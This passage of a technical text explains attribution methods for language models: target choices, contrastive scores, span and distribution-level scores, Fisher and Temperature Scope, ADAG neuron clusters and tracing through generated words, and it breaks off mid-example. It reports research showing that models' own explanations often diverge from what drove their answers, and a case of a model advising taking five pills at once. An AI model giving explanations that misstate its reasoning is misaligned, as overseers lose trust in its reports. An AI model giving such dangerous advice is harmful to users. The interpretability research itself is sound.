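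Choosing the probability or the log-probability as the target often makes little difference. For a given input, their gradients differ only by the factor p(w), which is the same for every input token, so gradient norms and input × gradient rank the tokens identically. Leave-one-out also gives identical rankings for a single output token, because the removal that leaves the lowest probability also leaves the lowest log-probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) similarly describes preliminary tests on image models in which the two targets, with few exceptions, gave maps with no noticeable difference.

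Integrated Gradients can give different attributions for the probability and the log-probability, because p(w) changes along the path. For example, consider a path with two steps and a full vocabulary that includes English words. In the first step, "noir" has a probability of 0.01, and "French" contributes 5 to its log-probability while "black" contributes 1. In the second step, the probability is 0.8, and the contributions are 0.5 and 2. The log-probability totals are 5.5 for "French" and 3 for "black". For the probability, each contribution is multiplied by 0.01 or 0.8, which gives 0.45 for "French" and 1.61 for "black". The totals differ because much of the log-probability attribution comes from making the word possible at all, while nearly all of the probability attribution comes from the final rise.

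Nguyen measured these differences in OLMoE-1B-7B, using Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline on 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. In the table, overlap is the share of the five top-scoring prompt tokens that two targets have in common.

| Targets compared | Rank correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
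| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

On average, changing the target replaces two or three of the top five tokens. Some of this may be numerical error, because Integrated Gradients had large completeness residuals on this model, and errors of that size could reorder tokens by themselves. The figures apply only to Integrated Gradients, since gradients at a single input rank tokens identically for the log-probability and the probability.

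For a single token, the log-probability is usually the best choice because it takes the other candidate tokens into account. Captum, an open-source attribution library, uses it by default for removal-based methods and offers the probability as the alternative, according to its documentation page *LLM Attribution Classes*.

### Why this token rather than another?

A log-probability score still mixes many questions together. To write "barking", a model has to settle on a verb, on the ending "-ing" and on something that dogs do, and different input words may be responsible for each choice. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separate these choices by asking why the model predicted token a rather than token b. The target is

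f = z(a) − z(b) = log p(a) − log p(b).

The two versions are equal because both log-probabilities subtract the same softmax term. Any term added equally to every logit also cancels, so Srinivas and Fleuret's objection does not apply to this target.

In the toy example, the scores for "noir" rather than "blanc" are 3 − 3 = 0 for "French", 2 − (−1) = 3 for "black" and 0 − (−2) = 2 for "dog". For "noir" rather than "brun", they are 0, 2 and 0. So "dog" contributes to the choice of "noir" over "blanc" but not over "brun". The ordinary log-probability score is the average of these contrastive scores, weighted by the probability of each alternative. For "black", this gives 0.114 × 3 + 0.042 × 2 = 0.43, as in the table.

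Yin and Neubig applied the idea to gradient norms, input × gradient and erasure, which sets one token's embedding to zero. In their main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Plain input × gradient gives the highest score to "from", the last word of the prompt. This is reasonable because "from" rules out verbs without "-ing", but it does not explain why the model chose "barking" in particular. The word "dog" stands out when the alternative is "crying", and "stop" stands out when the alternative is "walking", since "stop" suggests an activity that someone wants to end.

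They then tested whether contrastive scores identify the word that determines which output is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". They tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on 12 grammatical patterns. The table shows GPT-2's results on four of them, using input × gradient. The measure is the average of 1 divided by the determining word's rank, so it equals 1 if that word always ranks first.

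| Pattern | Average distance to the deciding word | Random scores | Plain | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "teenagers … themselves" | 2.9 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't" | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| "this mouse", not "this mice" | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| "Jeffrey hasn't", not "haven't" | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Contrastive scores did better on average across the patterns, and Yin and Neubig found that the gain usually grew with the distance to the deciding word. The table suggests this may be because plain input × gradient tends to favour the last word before the prediction, so it scores very well when that is the deciding word and worse than random when the deciding word is further back. The test also assumes that the models rely on the words grammarians would point to, but a model could pick the right form by relying on other words.

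In a second experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning read texts and guessed which of two possible next words GPT-2 had preferred, making 4,000 guesses in all. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with plain input × gradient and 65.6 per cent with the contrastive version. With erasure, the figures were 63.1 per cent for the plain version and 64.6 for the contrastive one. The contrastive versions' advantage of about 1.5 points was small and only just statistically significant. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, accuracy stayed between 47 and 52 per cent with every kind of explanation, so none of them helped people much to predict the model's mistakes.

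### Choosing the alternative

A contrastive score depends on both the token the model wrote and the alternative it is compared with. Yin and Neubig fixed one target word, compared it with 10,000 alternatives in 500 sentences from Wikipedia, and grouped the alternatives whose explanations were similar. For "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". For "black", one group consisted mostly of colours and another of nationalities and regions. The explanation for why the model wrote "black" can therefore differ depending on whether the alternative is "white" or "Asian".

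In translation, there is often a natural alternative to compare with the chosen output. In one example, a model translates "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today" into French and has to choose between "il" and "elle" for "it". Explaining "il" on its own highlights the English word "vase", which cannot fully explain the choice because English nouns have no gender. Explaining why the model chose "il" over "elle" also highlights "nouveau vase" in the French text already written, where the masculine adjective shows the gender.

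A model's mistake often has no correct token to contrast with the wrong one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for pairs of wrong and correct tokens in 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. For the wrong token, they took the first one that made the response go wrong; four language models proposed candidates and people checked them. For the correct token, they took the highest-ranked one that led to a correct response when used in place of the wrong one. They also required the wrong token's logit to be higher by more than 1, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable.

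| Benchmark | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (long tasks for agents) | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 270 | 19.6% |

About a fifth of the failures passed all the tests. The rest include mistakes that build up over many steps and cases where the model was too weak to recover even when given the right token. Conclusions from the usable pairs may not apply to these other failures.

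Tan and colleagues computed AttnLRP scores for the logit difference in each usable pair. Input tokens with positive scores support the wrong output token, and those with negative scores support the right one. In one IFEval case, the user asked for a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and added a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted heavily against the comma, but it did not in this model. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the word had a clearly negative score.

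On three of the benchmarks, Tan and colleagues could identify a likely cause of most errors from the token scores alone, usually a relevant word with too little influence. They judged this by reading the highlighted texts, and knowing the right answer could have influenced which words they thought should have mattered. A removal test gives some independent support, since masking about two of the top-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to stop the model from choosing the wrong token.

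On MATH, by contrast, many failures remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the scores through the model's layers. In one of them, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175²⁰ after "1.4" and wrote 0 instead of 1. This is a calculation error, which a ranking of the input tokens is unlikely to reveal.

Tan and colleagues also ran the IFEval failures through larger models and found that the scores, including those for the instructions, became more negative. They take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But part of the shift is almost automatic, because the scores roughly add up to the logit difference, which falls whenever a larger model favours the right token more. The change in the instructions' share is therefore more informative.

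### Spans

People often want to explain a phrase or a sentence. The usual target is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

f = Σ log p(y_t | prompt, y_1 … y_(t−1)), for every t in the span.

In the translation table, removing "French" lowered the log-probability of "Le" by 2.3 and of "chien" by 0.3, so "French" scores 2.6 for the span "Le chien". For the same span, "dog" scores 0.4 + 4.6 = 5.0 and "black" scores 0. For "est noir", "French" scores 0.1, "dog" scores 0 and "black" scores 2.5. Captum can display scores for one output token, the whole response or the sum over a chosen span.

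Any method that satisfies linearity allows this addition, but gradient norms do not. If an input token has the gradient (3, 0) for one output token and (−3, 0) for the next, each norm is 3, but the norm of the summed gradient for the pair is 0.

Summing log-probabilities over a span can also hide an input word's influence. A word that raises one token's log-probability by 2 and lowers another's by 2 gets a score of zero for the span, although it influenced both. The sum includes every token in the span, even those that only set the style, so scoring just the date in a sentence shows where the date came from more clearly than scoring the whole sentence.

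### Semantic Scope

Liu and colleagues look for political associations in a model using Semantic Scope, one of their Jacobian Scopes, which computes the gradient norm with the logit of one chosen token as the target. They applied it to LLaMA-3.2 1B as it completed a description of a person. "Columbia" had the highest influence on the word "liberal", and "the South" had the highest influence on "conservative". In another example, with instructions like those developers give a chatbot, the scores linked "truthful" to "deceive" and "nice" to "argue".

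The political example suggests that the model associates places and institutions with political views, which Liu and colleagues present only as a potential bias. The scores are norms, which have no sign, so they cannot show that "Columbia" made "liberal" more likely. "Columbia" might also have raised the logit of "conservative" just as much. A signed contrast between the two words, such as input × gradient for z("liberal") − z("conservative"), would settle both points for small changes to the input. Replacing "Columbia" with another university's name would be a good further check.

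Semantic Scope is less suitable when many different tokens would be equally good outputs. When a model forecasts a series of numbers, for example, "84" may be only one of about 20 plausible values. Using a target that covers the whole distribution avoids the need to pick one.

### Comparing an answer with its explanation

Output-specific scores also make it possible to compare two outputs from the same prompt. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, ask whether the words that drive a model's answer also drive the explanation it gives afterwards. Their experiment has four steps:

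1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. Given the question and its own answer, it writes five different explanations.
3. An attribution method scores the input words for the answer and again for each explanation. The target is the summed log-probability of the text in question.
4. A rank correlation compares the scores for the answer with those for each explanation, leaving out punctuation and formatting.

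Admoni and colleagues studied two LLaMA models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets, covering more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. They computed attributions with LIME, which fits a linear formula to random removals, and with a version of Integrated Gradients. The average correlation was 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with Integrated Gradients.

Explanations of the same answer also varied. For the 8-billion-parameter model on ECQA, a dataset of common-sense questions, the worst of the five explanations averaged a correlation of 0.05 under LIME and the best averaged 0.32. In one example, the smaller model chose "windy" in a question about sailing, and the words "sails" and "windy" had driven the choice. Its best explanation was that wind fills the sails, while its worst was mostly about calm seas. Correct and incorrect answers had almost the same average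 correlations, so a high correlation doesn't indicate that the answer is right.

Even accurate explanations could produce these low correlations, because an explanation would still draw on different input words from a one-word answer. An explanation can run to 400 tokens, and its summed log-probability depends on all of them, including phrases that restate the question or introduce the next point. Comparing explanations of the same answer with each other is fairer, because this problem affects all of them.

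Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the explanation with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest. On ECQA, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average under LIME from 0.18 to 0.21, with almost no change in accuracy. Training the model to imitate the best explanations lowered the average to 0.11.

The improvement largely disappeared when Admoni and colleagues measured it with a different attribution method from the one used in training. They conclude that the methods capture different kinds of relevance. However, in their own comparison across 10,880 ECQA questions, LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked the same explanation first about 20 per cent of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 per cent. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as often, so at least one of the methods, and possibly both, may be a poor guide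 to which explanation matches the answer.

Admoni and colleagues reply that training did not just exploit the quirks of one attribution method, because a second similarity measure that they had not trained on also improved. But that measure compares scores from the same attribution method, so it would probably improve even if training had only exploited that method's quirks.

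## Attribution to the output in general

General attribution scores input tokens for their influence on the output as a whole, without singling out one output token. Few researchers use the term, and those who do this kind of attribution measure different things. Nguyen uses "span-level prompt attribution" for scoring the prompt's influence on a complete answer. Liu and colleagues call two of their Jacobian Scopes target-blind because they measure influence on the model's whole prediction for the next position rather than on a chosen token. In MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues count a part of the input as important if changing it makes the model write a significantly different text.

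A score can be general because it covers every position in the answer, or because it covers every token the model might have written at one position:

| | The token the model wrote | Every token it might have written |
|---|---|---|
| One position | Log-probability of "noir" | Predicted distribution after "Le chien est" |
| Whole answer | Log-probability of "Le chien est noir" | Predicted distributions at all four positions |

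Only the top-left entry is fully output-specific. Adding up the top row's scores over the answer gives the bottom row, and comparing whole distributions gives the right column.

### Adding up scores over the answer

These new invented figures for the translation example cover every word of the English sentence. Each entry shows how much the log-probability of a French word falls when we remove one English word and leave the answer as it is.

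| Word removed | Le | chien | est | noir | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| "dog" | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| "is" | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| "black" | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Column total | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

The log-probability of the answer is the sum of its four tokens' log-probabilities, so each row total is the fall in log-probability for the whole answer. Removing "dog" makes the answer about 81 times less probable (e to the power 4.4), and removing "black" makes it about 15 times less probable. "Dog" therefore has the most influence on the answer as a whole, although "black" has far more influence on "noir".

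For leave-one-out and Shapley values, Captum records the log-probability of each answer token and of the whole answer for every altered prompt. For gradient methods, it scores the answer tokens one at a time and adds up the results. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, it returns only scores for the whole answer.

The addition works for log-probabilities but not for probabilities. Suppose the four answer tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.84, so that the answer has a probability of 0.54. Removing "dog" lowers the token probabilities by 0.50, 0.76, 0.16 and 0.28. These drops add up to 1.70, but the answer's probability can fall by at most 0.54, and it falls by almost that much. Removing "black" lowers the answer's probability by 0.51, so the two words look nearly equal, although their log-probability scores are 4.4 for "dog" and 2.7 for "black".

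### Sums, peaks and cancelling signs

Dividing the row totals by the number of answer tokens gives means, such as 1.1 for "dog". The ranking stays the same within one answer, but means are more useful for comparing answers of different lengths, because a sum tends to grow with the answer's length.

Ranking input tokens by the largest entry in each row, instead of the row's sum, can change the order. Suppose a prompt asks for a formal tone and mentions a person named Okafor, and the model writes 100 tokens. The word "formal" raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1, and "Okafor" raises that of a single token by 5. "Formal" ranks first by sum, 10 to 5, but "Okafor" ranks first by largest entry, 5 to 0.1. Both rankings are valid, but the sum favours words with a slight influence on every token, while the largest entry favours words with a strong influence on at least one.

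Positive and negative scores can cancel in a row total, as they can in the total for a span. Adding up absolute values avoids this, but the result no longer equals the change in the answer's log-probability, and noise accumulates. If each of 400 scores has an independent random error of plus or minus 0.05, the errors in a signed sum mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 1, while the absolute sum is 20 even for a word with no influence. For long answers, it is therefore safer to report the positive and negative totals separately and to treat small absolute totals with suspicion.

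Analysts may also want to leave out punctuation and formatting. The simple way is to compute the whole table and ignore those columns. When the user supplies the answer, Captum's option for skipping tokens instead deletes them from the answer before the model scores it. The model then scores later words without the deleted tokens in their context, which can change those words' scores.

### Scores for the output side

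Each column total measures how much a French word depended on the English sentence. "chien" has the highest total, 3.3, and "Le" the lowest, 1.8. An engineer looking for invented details in a summary might start with the words whose columns have low totals, since the source text had little measured effect on them. A low total doesn't prove that a detail was invented, however. The model may have predicted the word from grammar or from its own earlier words, and a fact that appears twice in the source can produce zeros throughout the column.

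With leave-one-out, a column total is the sum of the effects of separate removals, and this sum usually differs from the effect of removing the whole sentence. Methods that satisfy completeness avoid this problem.

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, summarise attribution scores for both input and output tokens. ELIA is a web application that explains the behaviour of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It computes a table of scores, takes the peak and mean for each token, and finds the strongest links between input and output tokens. A second model then receives the table as a heatmap, with a list of the most influential input tokens and the most affected output tokens, and writes an explanation in plain language.

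Some evidence suggests that people need this help. Eighteen computer science students tried the application, and the attribution heatmap got the lowest median rating for ease of use in the study, 3 out of 5. Eidt and Feldhus also checked 204 claims from the written explanations against these tables, and the tables supported 181 of them. This check could not detect a table that misrepresented the model.

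### Comparing whole distributions

All the scores in the table are for words the model wrote. Suppose a model gives "noir" a probability of 0.5, "blanc" 0.4 and "brun" 0.1 after "Le chien est", and removing an input word changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The removed word's score for "noir" is 0, even though the probabilities of "blanc" and "brun" have changed a lot.

The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original distribution and q the new one, then

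KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) [ log p(w) − log q(w) ].

The bracketed term is the leave-one-out score for token w, the fall in its log-probability. KL divergence is the average of this score over all the tokens the model might have written, weighted by their original probabilities. In the example, the falls are 0 for "noir", 1.39 for "blanc" and −1.39 for "brun", and the weighted average is 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.1 × 1.39 = 0.42. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It shows that an input token changed the prediction, but not which outputs the token favoured.

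HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, combines a masking term, which is a KL divergence, with the curvature of one chosen token's log-probability. Its scores therefore mix general and output-specific attribution. For example, an input word that only moves probability from "blanc" to "brun" can get credit in an explanation of "noir".

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, compare whole distributions over a whole answer. They remove one sentence of the context at a time, have the model rescore the original answer, and measure how far the predicted distribution moves at each position. The sentence's score is the sum over all positions. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares p and q with their average, m:

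JSD(p, q) = 0.5 KL(p, m) + 0.5 KL(q, m).

It is 0.10 in the example and cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. This limit prevents one position from dominating the sum, but it also means a sentence that completely determines one crucial word, such as a date, can score lower than a sentence that slightly changes the wording throughout.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three question-answering datasets with four models of between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. They counted how often the top-scoring sentence was one that the dataset marked as evidence, and report an average improvement of about 10.7 per cent over three earlier methods, including ContextCite. This supports whole-distribution scores less strongly than it seems to. The marked sentences show what supports the answer, which need not be what the model used. Also, none of the earlier methods was plain leave-one-out on the answer's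 log-probability, so the gain may come from removing sentences one by one rather than from looking at the whole distribution.

### Fisher Scope

An ordinary gradient of the KL divergence would give every input token a score of zero. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and cannot be negative, so it is at a minimum at the original input, where its slope is zero. The formula gives the same result. A tiny change in log p(w) equals the change in p(w) divided by p(w), so weighting it by p(w) leaves just the change in p(w). These changes add up to zero over the vocabulary because probabilities always add up to 1.

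What remains is the second-order change, which grows with the square of the nudge. Moving a 50–50 prediction to 51–49 gives a KL divergence of 0.0002, and moving it twice as far, to 52–48, gives 0.0008. For a small nudge that changes the logits by δz(w),

KL ≈ ½ × variance of δz(w),

where the variance weights each token w by its probability. The previous section's toy example, with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 for "noir", "blanc" and "brun", shows how this works. The variances in the last column come from the logit slopes.

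| Input token | Logit slopes ("noir", "blanc", "brun") | Slope for log-probability of "noir" | Variance of logit slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French" | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "black" | 2, −1, 0 | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| "dog" | 0, −2, 0 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

"French" again scores zero, while "black" moves the logits furthest apart and so changes the distribution most.

In a real model, Liu and colleagues work with the final list of numbers, y, which the model multiplies by a matrix W to get the logits. The variance for any small change in y comes from the Fisher information matrix,

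F = Wᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) W,

where diag(p) is a table with the probabilities along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A change δy in the final list produces a KL divergence of about ½ δyᵀ F δy. The matrix depends only on W and the predicted probabilities, so once the model has run, no further runs are necessary to obtain it.

Fisher Scope then scores the input tokens in three steps:

1. Find the principal direction of F, called u₁. Among all changes to y of the same small size, a change in this direction alters the distribution most.
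2. Hold u₁ fixed and use the single number u₁ · y as the target.
3. Compute the gradient of this target with one backward pass, and take its norm at each input token.

The score is ‖u₁ᵀJ‖, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to the token's embedding. Unlike HETA, it needs no second derivatives of the network, because the terms containing them are multiplied by the gradient of the KL divergence, which is zero.

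Keeping one direction is a large simplification. Nudging a token's embedding in random directions would change the distribution, on average, in proportion to

Σ λᵢ ‖uᵢᵀJ‖²,

where the sum runs over all the directions of F and λᵢ is the sensitivity of each. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, the first direction accounted for about 37 per cent of the total sensitivity, averaged over 1,000 passages, and the first ten for about 65 per cent. Even so, using 256 directions improved the results on Liu and colleagues' test only marginally and took 256 times as many backward passes. The first direction seems to be enough for ranking tokens, at least on that test, though it is a stretch to say that it explains the full distribution.

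Liu and colleagues recommend Fisher Scope for predictions with several good continuations. They applied it to LLaMA-3.2 3B as it translated Dante's *Inferno*. For the Italian "mondo", the model gave "world" a high probability, and the scores were concentrated on "mondo". For a phrase that means roughly "I pray thee to bring me to another's mind", the model divided its probability among different wordings, and the scores were spread over several Italian words.

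### Temperature Scope and confidence

Temperature Scope's target is the model's confidence, measured as the length of the final list, ‖y‖, regardless of whether the model is right. The direction of the list fixes the proportions between the logits, and its length scales them all together without changing the order of the tokens. If "noir" has a logit of 4 and the other two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the probability of "noir" is 0.84. Doubling the length doubles the logits and raises this probability to 0.98, while halving the length lowers it to 0.63.

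The score is the norm of the gradient of ‖y‖ at each input token. A norm has no sign, so the score doesn't show whether a token made the model more or less confident.

Liu and colleagues designed the method for forecasting series of numbers. LLaMA-3.2 has one token for each two-digit number, and its forecasts often form a bell curve over these tokens. If the curve otherwise keeps the same shape, its variance is inversely proportional to ‖y‖, so the scores show which earlier numbers made the forecast narrower or wider. When the language model continued a chaotic series from a simplified weather model, the highest scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the latest numbers. This fits the idea that the language model forecasts by finding a similar pattern and copying what came next. For a random walk, which has no patterns to reuse, the scores were mostly higher towards the end of the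 series.

For ordinary text, Liu and colleagues argue that attributing ‖y‖ gives the same ranking as attributing entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Their argument requires the length of y to change while its direction stays the same. In these models the length cannot change unless the direction does, because a final normalisation layer has already rescaled the list to a standard size and multiplied each number by a learned weight. The length varies only because the weights stretch some directions more than others. If the weights were all equal, ‖y‖ would be the same for every input and every score would be zero. Temperature Scope may still be a useful score, but the argument does not show that it ranks tokens by their effect on the entropy. An analyst who wants that ranking can use entropy as the target, since its gradient is non-zero in general.

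### Why target-blind scores do well on a one-token test

Liu and colleagues also tested the Scopes with their token-zeroing test, which measures the fall in the correct next token's log-probability. In each of the 12 model-dataset combinations, they compared the best Scope, which was always Fisher or Temperature, with the better of input × gradient and Integrated Gradients. The Scope was significantly better in 10 combinations, and one comparison was inconclusive. Integrated Gradients did better in the other, German–English translation with Gemma-3 4B. When the test used filler tokens instead of zeros, a Scope had the best or joint best average in all 12 combinations, including this one.

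The winning margins ranged from 0.03 to 0.16, on scores mostly between 0.8 and 1.9. The most informative comparison is between Fisher Scope and Semantic Scope, because both take the norm of a single gradient and differ only in the target. Fisher Scope had the higher average in all 12 combinations, by 0.01 to 0.14.

This is surprising, since the test measures a single output token and Fisher Scope computes its scores without specifying that token. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the input tokens that shift the whole output distribution are also the ones that most affect the likely outputs. They add that measuring effects on the distribution identifies these input tokens more reliably than measuring effects on any one token's logit.

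Fisher Scope may have won the comparison simply because it was closer to what the test measured. The test measured the correct token's log-probability, which depends on the rival tokens as well as the correct token's logit. Fisher Scope takes the rivals into account, while the three target-specific methods attributed only the logit. Logit and log-probability attributions can rank input tokens quite differently, as Nguyen found for Integrated Gradients on another model.

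The mathematics supports this when only two next tokens, a and b, are plausible. Let w(a) and w(b) be their rows in W. Then

F = p(a) p(b) [w(a) − w(b)] [w(a) − w(b)]ᵀ,

and its principal direction is w(a) − w(b). The gradient of log p(a) with respect to y is p(b) [w(a) − w(b)], which points in the same direction. Fisher Scope therefore ranks the input tokens exactly as the gradient norm of the log-probability would, for either token. With three candidates the match is no longer exact, but it can be very close. If we treat the toy example's three logits as the final list, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.995, where 1 means identical. Fisher Scope is blind to the target in the sense that nobody tells it the correct token, but when that token is a leading candidate, the score is largely about it anyway.

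Real predictions have many more candidates, so this may account for only part of the advantage. It also does less to explain why Temperature Scope had the best or joint-best result in all four combinations with Qwen models. Adding the gradient norm of the log-probability to the comparison would help settle the matter. So would separating passages where the model gave the correct token a high probability from those where it did not, because Liu and colleagues' explanation concerns likely outputs.

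They also conclude that target-blind scores are faithful when the next token is unknown or there are several good options. In both datasets, each tested position had a single correct token, so the evidence for this conclusion comes from examples such as the Dante translation.

### ADAG: input and output scores for internal features

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, apply attribution to features inside the model and score each feature's links to both the input and the output. Their features are neurons, single units in the model's feed-forward blocks. If m is a neuron's activation, x(i) is the embedding of input token i and z(j) is the logit of a possible next token j, then

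input attribution to token i = x(i) · ∂m/∂x(i)

output contribution to token j = m × ∂z(j)/∂m.

ADAG uses two measures for a neuron, both forms of input × gradient. The first divides the neuron's activation among the input tokens, and the second measures how much the neuron adds to each logit. ADAG computes the gradients with a variant of relevance propagation that treats functions such as softmax as fixed multipliers.

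For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 when a model reads a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "Dallas" supplies 1.5 of the activation and "capital" supplies 0.5. The neuron adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and subtracts 1 from the logit of "Texas". "Dallas" therefore adds 1.5/2 × 3 = 2.25 to the logit of "Austin" through this neuron and subtracts 0.75 from the logit of "Texas".

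ADAG contains both general and output-specific attribution, though Arora and colleagues do not use those terms. It selects neurons to analyse by adding up the five highest logits and keeping the neurons that contribute more than 0.5 per cent of the total. This step is general because it does not single out any of the five tokens. The output contributions are output-specific because ADAG keeps a separate score for each token. The input attributions are neither, because their target is the neuron's activation, not the model's output.

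The general step can drop neurons that matter for a specific choice. A neuron that adds 3 to "Austin" and subtracts 3 from "Texas" strongly favours one over the other, but its contributions sum to zero, so ADAG would drop it. ADAG would keep a neuron that adds 1 to all five logits, because its contributions sum to 5, although it has no effect on the choice among them. ADAG accounts for opposing signs later, when it groups similar neurons into clusters, but this cannot recover neurons it has already dropped. The clustering treats two neurons as unrelated if their output contributions point in opposite directions overall. With 16 clusters, 0.1 per cent of the neuron pairs within clusters had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14 to 20 per cent for standard clustering methods.

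Separate output scores are useful in the Dallas example, which Arora and colleagues ran on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Switching off one cluster, labelled "Dallas Texas", lowered this to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Switching off another, labelled "capital city first token", made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 per cent. The first cluster helps the model choose the right state, and the second makes it name a city instead of the state. A single score for each cluster's influence on the output would not distinguish these roles.

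Language models write the cluster descriptions. They describe the input side from the tokens whose scores exceed a threshold, and the output side from the scores for each logit. Arora and colleagues measured how well another model could predict the scores from a description. For input attributions, the average correlation was about 0.77 with the automatic descriptions and 0.78 with those of a human expert. For output contributions, it was 0.81 with the automatic descriptions and 0.65 with the expert's.

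They also studied a prompt that sometimes leads the same model to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over and is in a hurry, and the model may recommend taking all five at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28 per cent of replies. Switching off a cluster that responded to "pills" raised this to 88 per cent, and doubling the activation of a cluster that responded to "ridiculous" raised it to 90 per cent. The target covered only the five most likely candidates for the first token of the reply, yet the clusters identified with it affected the advice in the full replies.

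## When the model's own words are inputs

Each token a language model generates becomes an input for the tokens that follow. In the translation example, "chien" is an output at the second step and an input at the third and fourth. A prompt word can therefore influence "noir" directly, or indirectly by influencing the earlier French words. The score of 0.1 that "French" received for "noir" measured only its direct influence.

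### How the scores divide

Nguyen measured how much attribution goes to a model's own words. OLMoE-1B-7B answered 120 questions in up to 16 tokens each, and Integrated Gradients scored everything in the input at each step. The absolute scores divided as follows:

| Part of the input | Average share |
|---|---|
| Formatting tokens | 36% |
| The model's own words | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt (standing instructions) | 10% |

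The formatting tokens mark where each turn of a chat begins and ends. Much of their share of the attribution went to the first token of the chat, which acts as an attention sink. The model's own words received slightly more attribution than the question, even though the answers were short and the first token of an answer has no earlier answer words, so all of its attribution goes to the prompt.

Nguyen then held the model's words fixed so that only prompt tokens could receive scores. The new ranking of the prompt tokens correlated at 0.63 with the old one, and the top five tokens in each had an average overlap of 0.56, so about two of the five changed. With leave-one-out, the ranking would have stayed the same. These figures are a rough guide at best, since they come from short answers and a single method, which had large completeness residuals on this model.

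### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating high scores on the model's own words as evidence that the prompt did not matter. His example is an invented fact in a summary. Suppose a document describes a company started by two French engineers, without saying where, and the summary reads "The company began in Paris". An engineer scores the whole input for its influence on "Paris" and reasons like this:

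1. "Paris" does not appear in the document.
2. Most of the attribution for "Paris" goes to "The company began in", and very little goes to the document.
3. Text with a small share of the attribution had little to do with the output.
4. Therefore the document did not cause the error, and the model made up "Paris" from its own words.

The first two statements may well be true, but the third is wrong. "The company began in" gets a high score because it makes a place name likely, though it would also raise the probability of Rome or Tokyo. If the engineer holds the summary's words fixed and scores only the document's words, "French" may get the highest score.

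The two readings suggest different fixes. If the model made up "Paris" from its own words, the engineer should change how it generates text, perhaps by sampling tokens less randomly. If "French" led to "Paris", it is better to edit the document, for example by adding where the company was founded.

Scoring only the document can miss some of its influence. If the summary had read "The French company began in Paris", the model could take "French" from its own summary, and the same word in the document might score close to zero. Nguyen acknowledges in a footnote that these scores cover only what the prompt contributes once the earlier words are given. Finding the rest requires tracing the influence back through the model's own words.

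### CAGE: tracing influence through earlier words

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this with a method named CAGE. It works on top of any attribution method that can score the input for one generated token:

1. For each token the model wrote, score all earlier tokens, both in the prompt and in the response.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their total, so that the weights leading into each generated token add up to 1.
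3. Treat each weight as an arrow from an earlier token to a later one. Together the arrows form a graph.
4. For every route from a prompt token to the answer, multiply the weights along the route.
5. Add up the products for all the routes from that prompt token.

If A is the table of weights, with one row for each receiving token, the last two steps amount to

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where A² covers routes with two arrows, A³ covers routes with three, and I is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because arrows only point forwards.

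Walker and Ewetz ran their tests on whole sentences, so this example also uses sentences, with invented weights. The prompt is "Tom has 3 boxes. Each box holds 4 pens. He gives away 2 pens. How many are left?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 − 2 = 10", and finally the answer, "10 pens". The table omits the question to save space.

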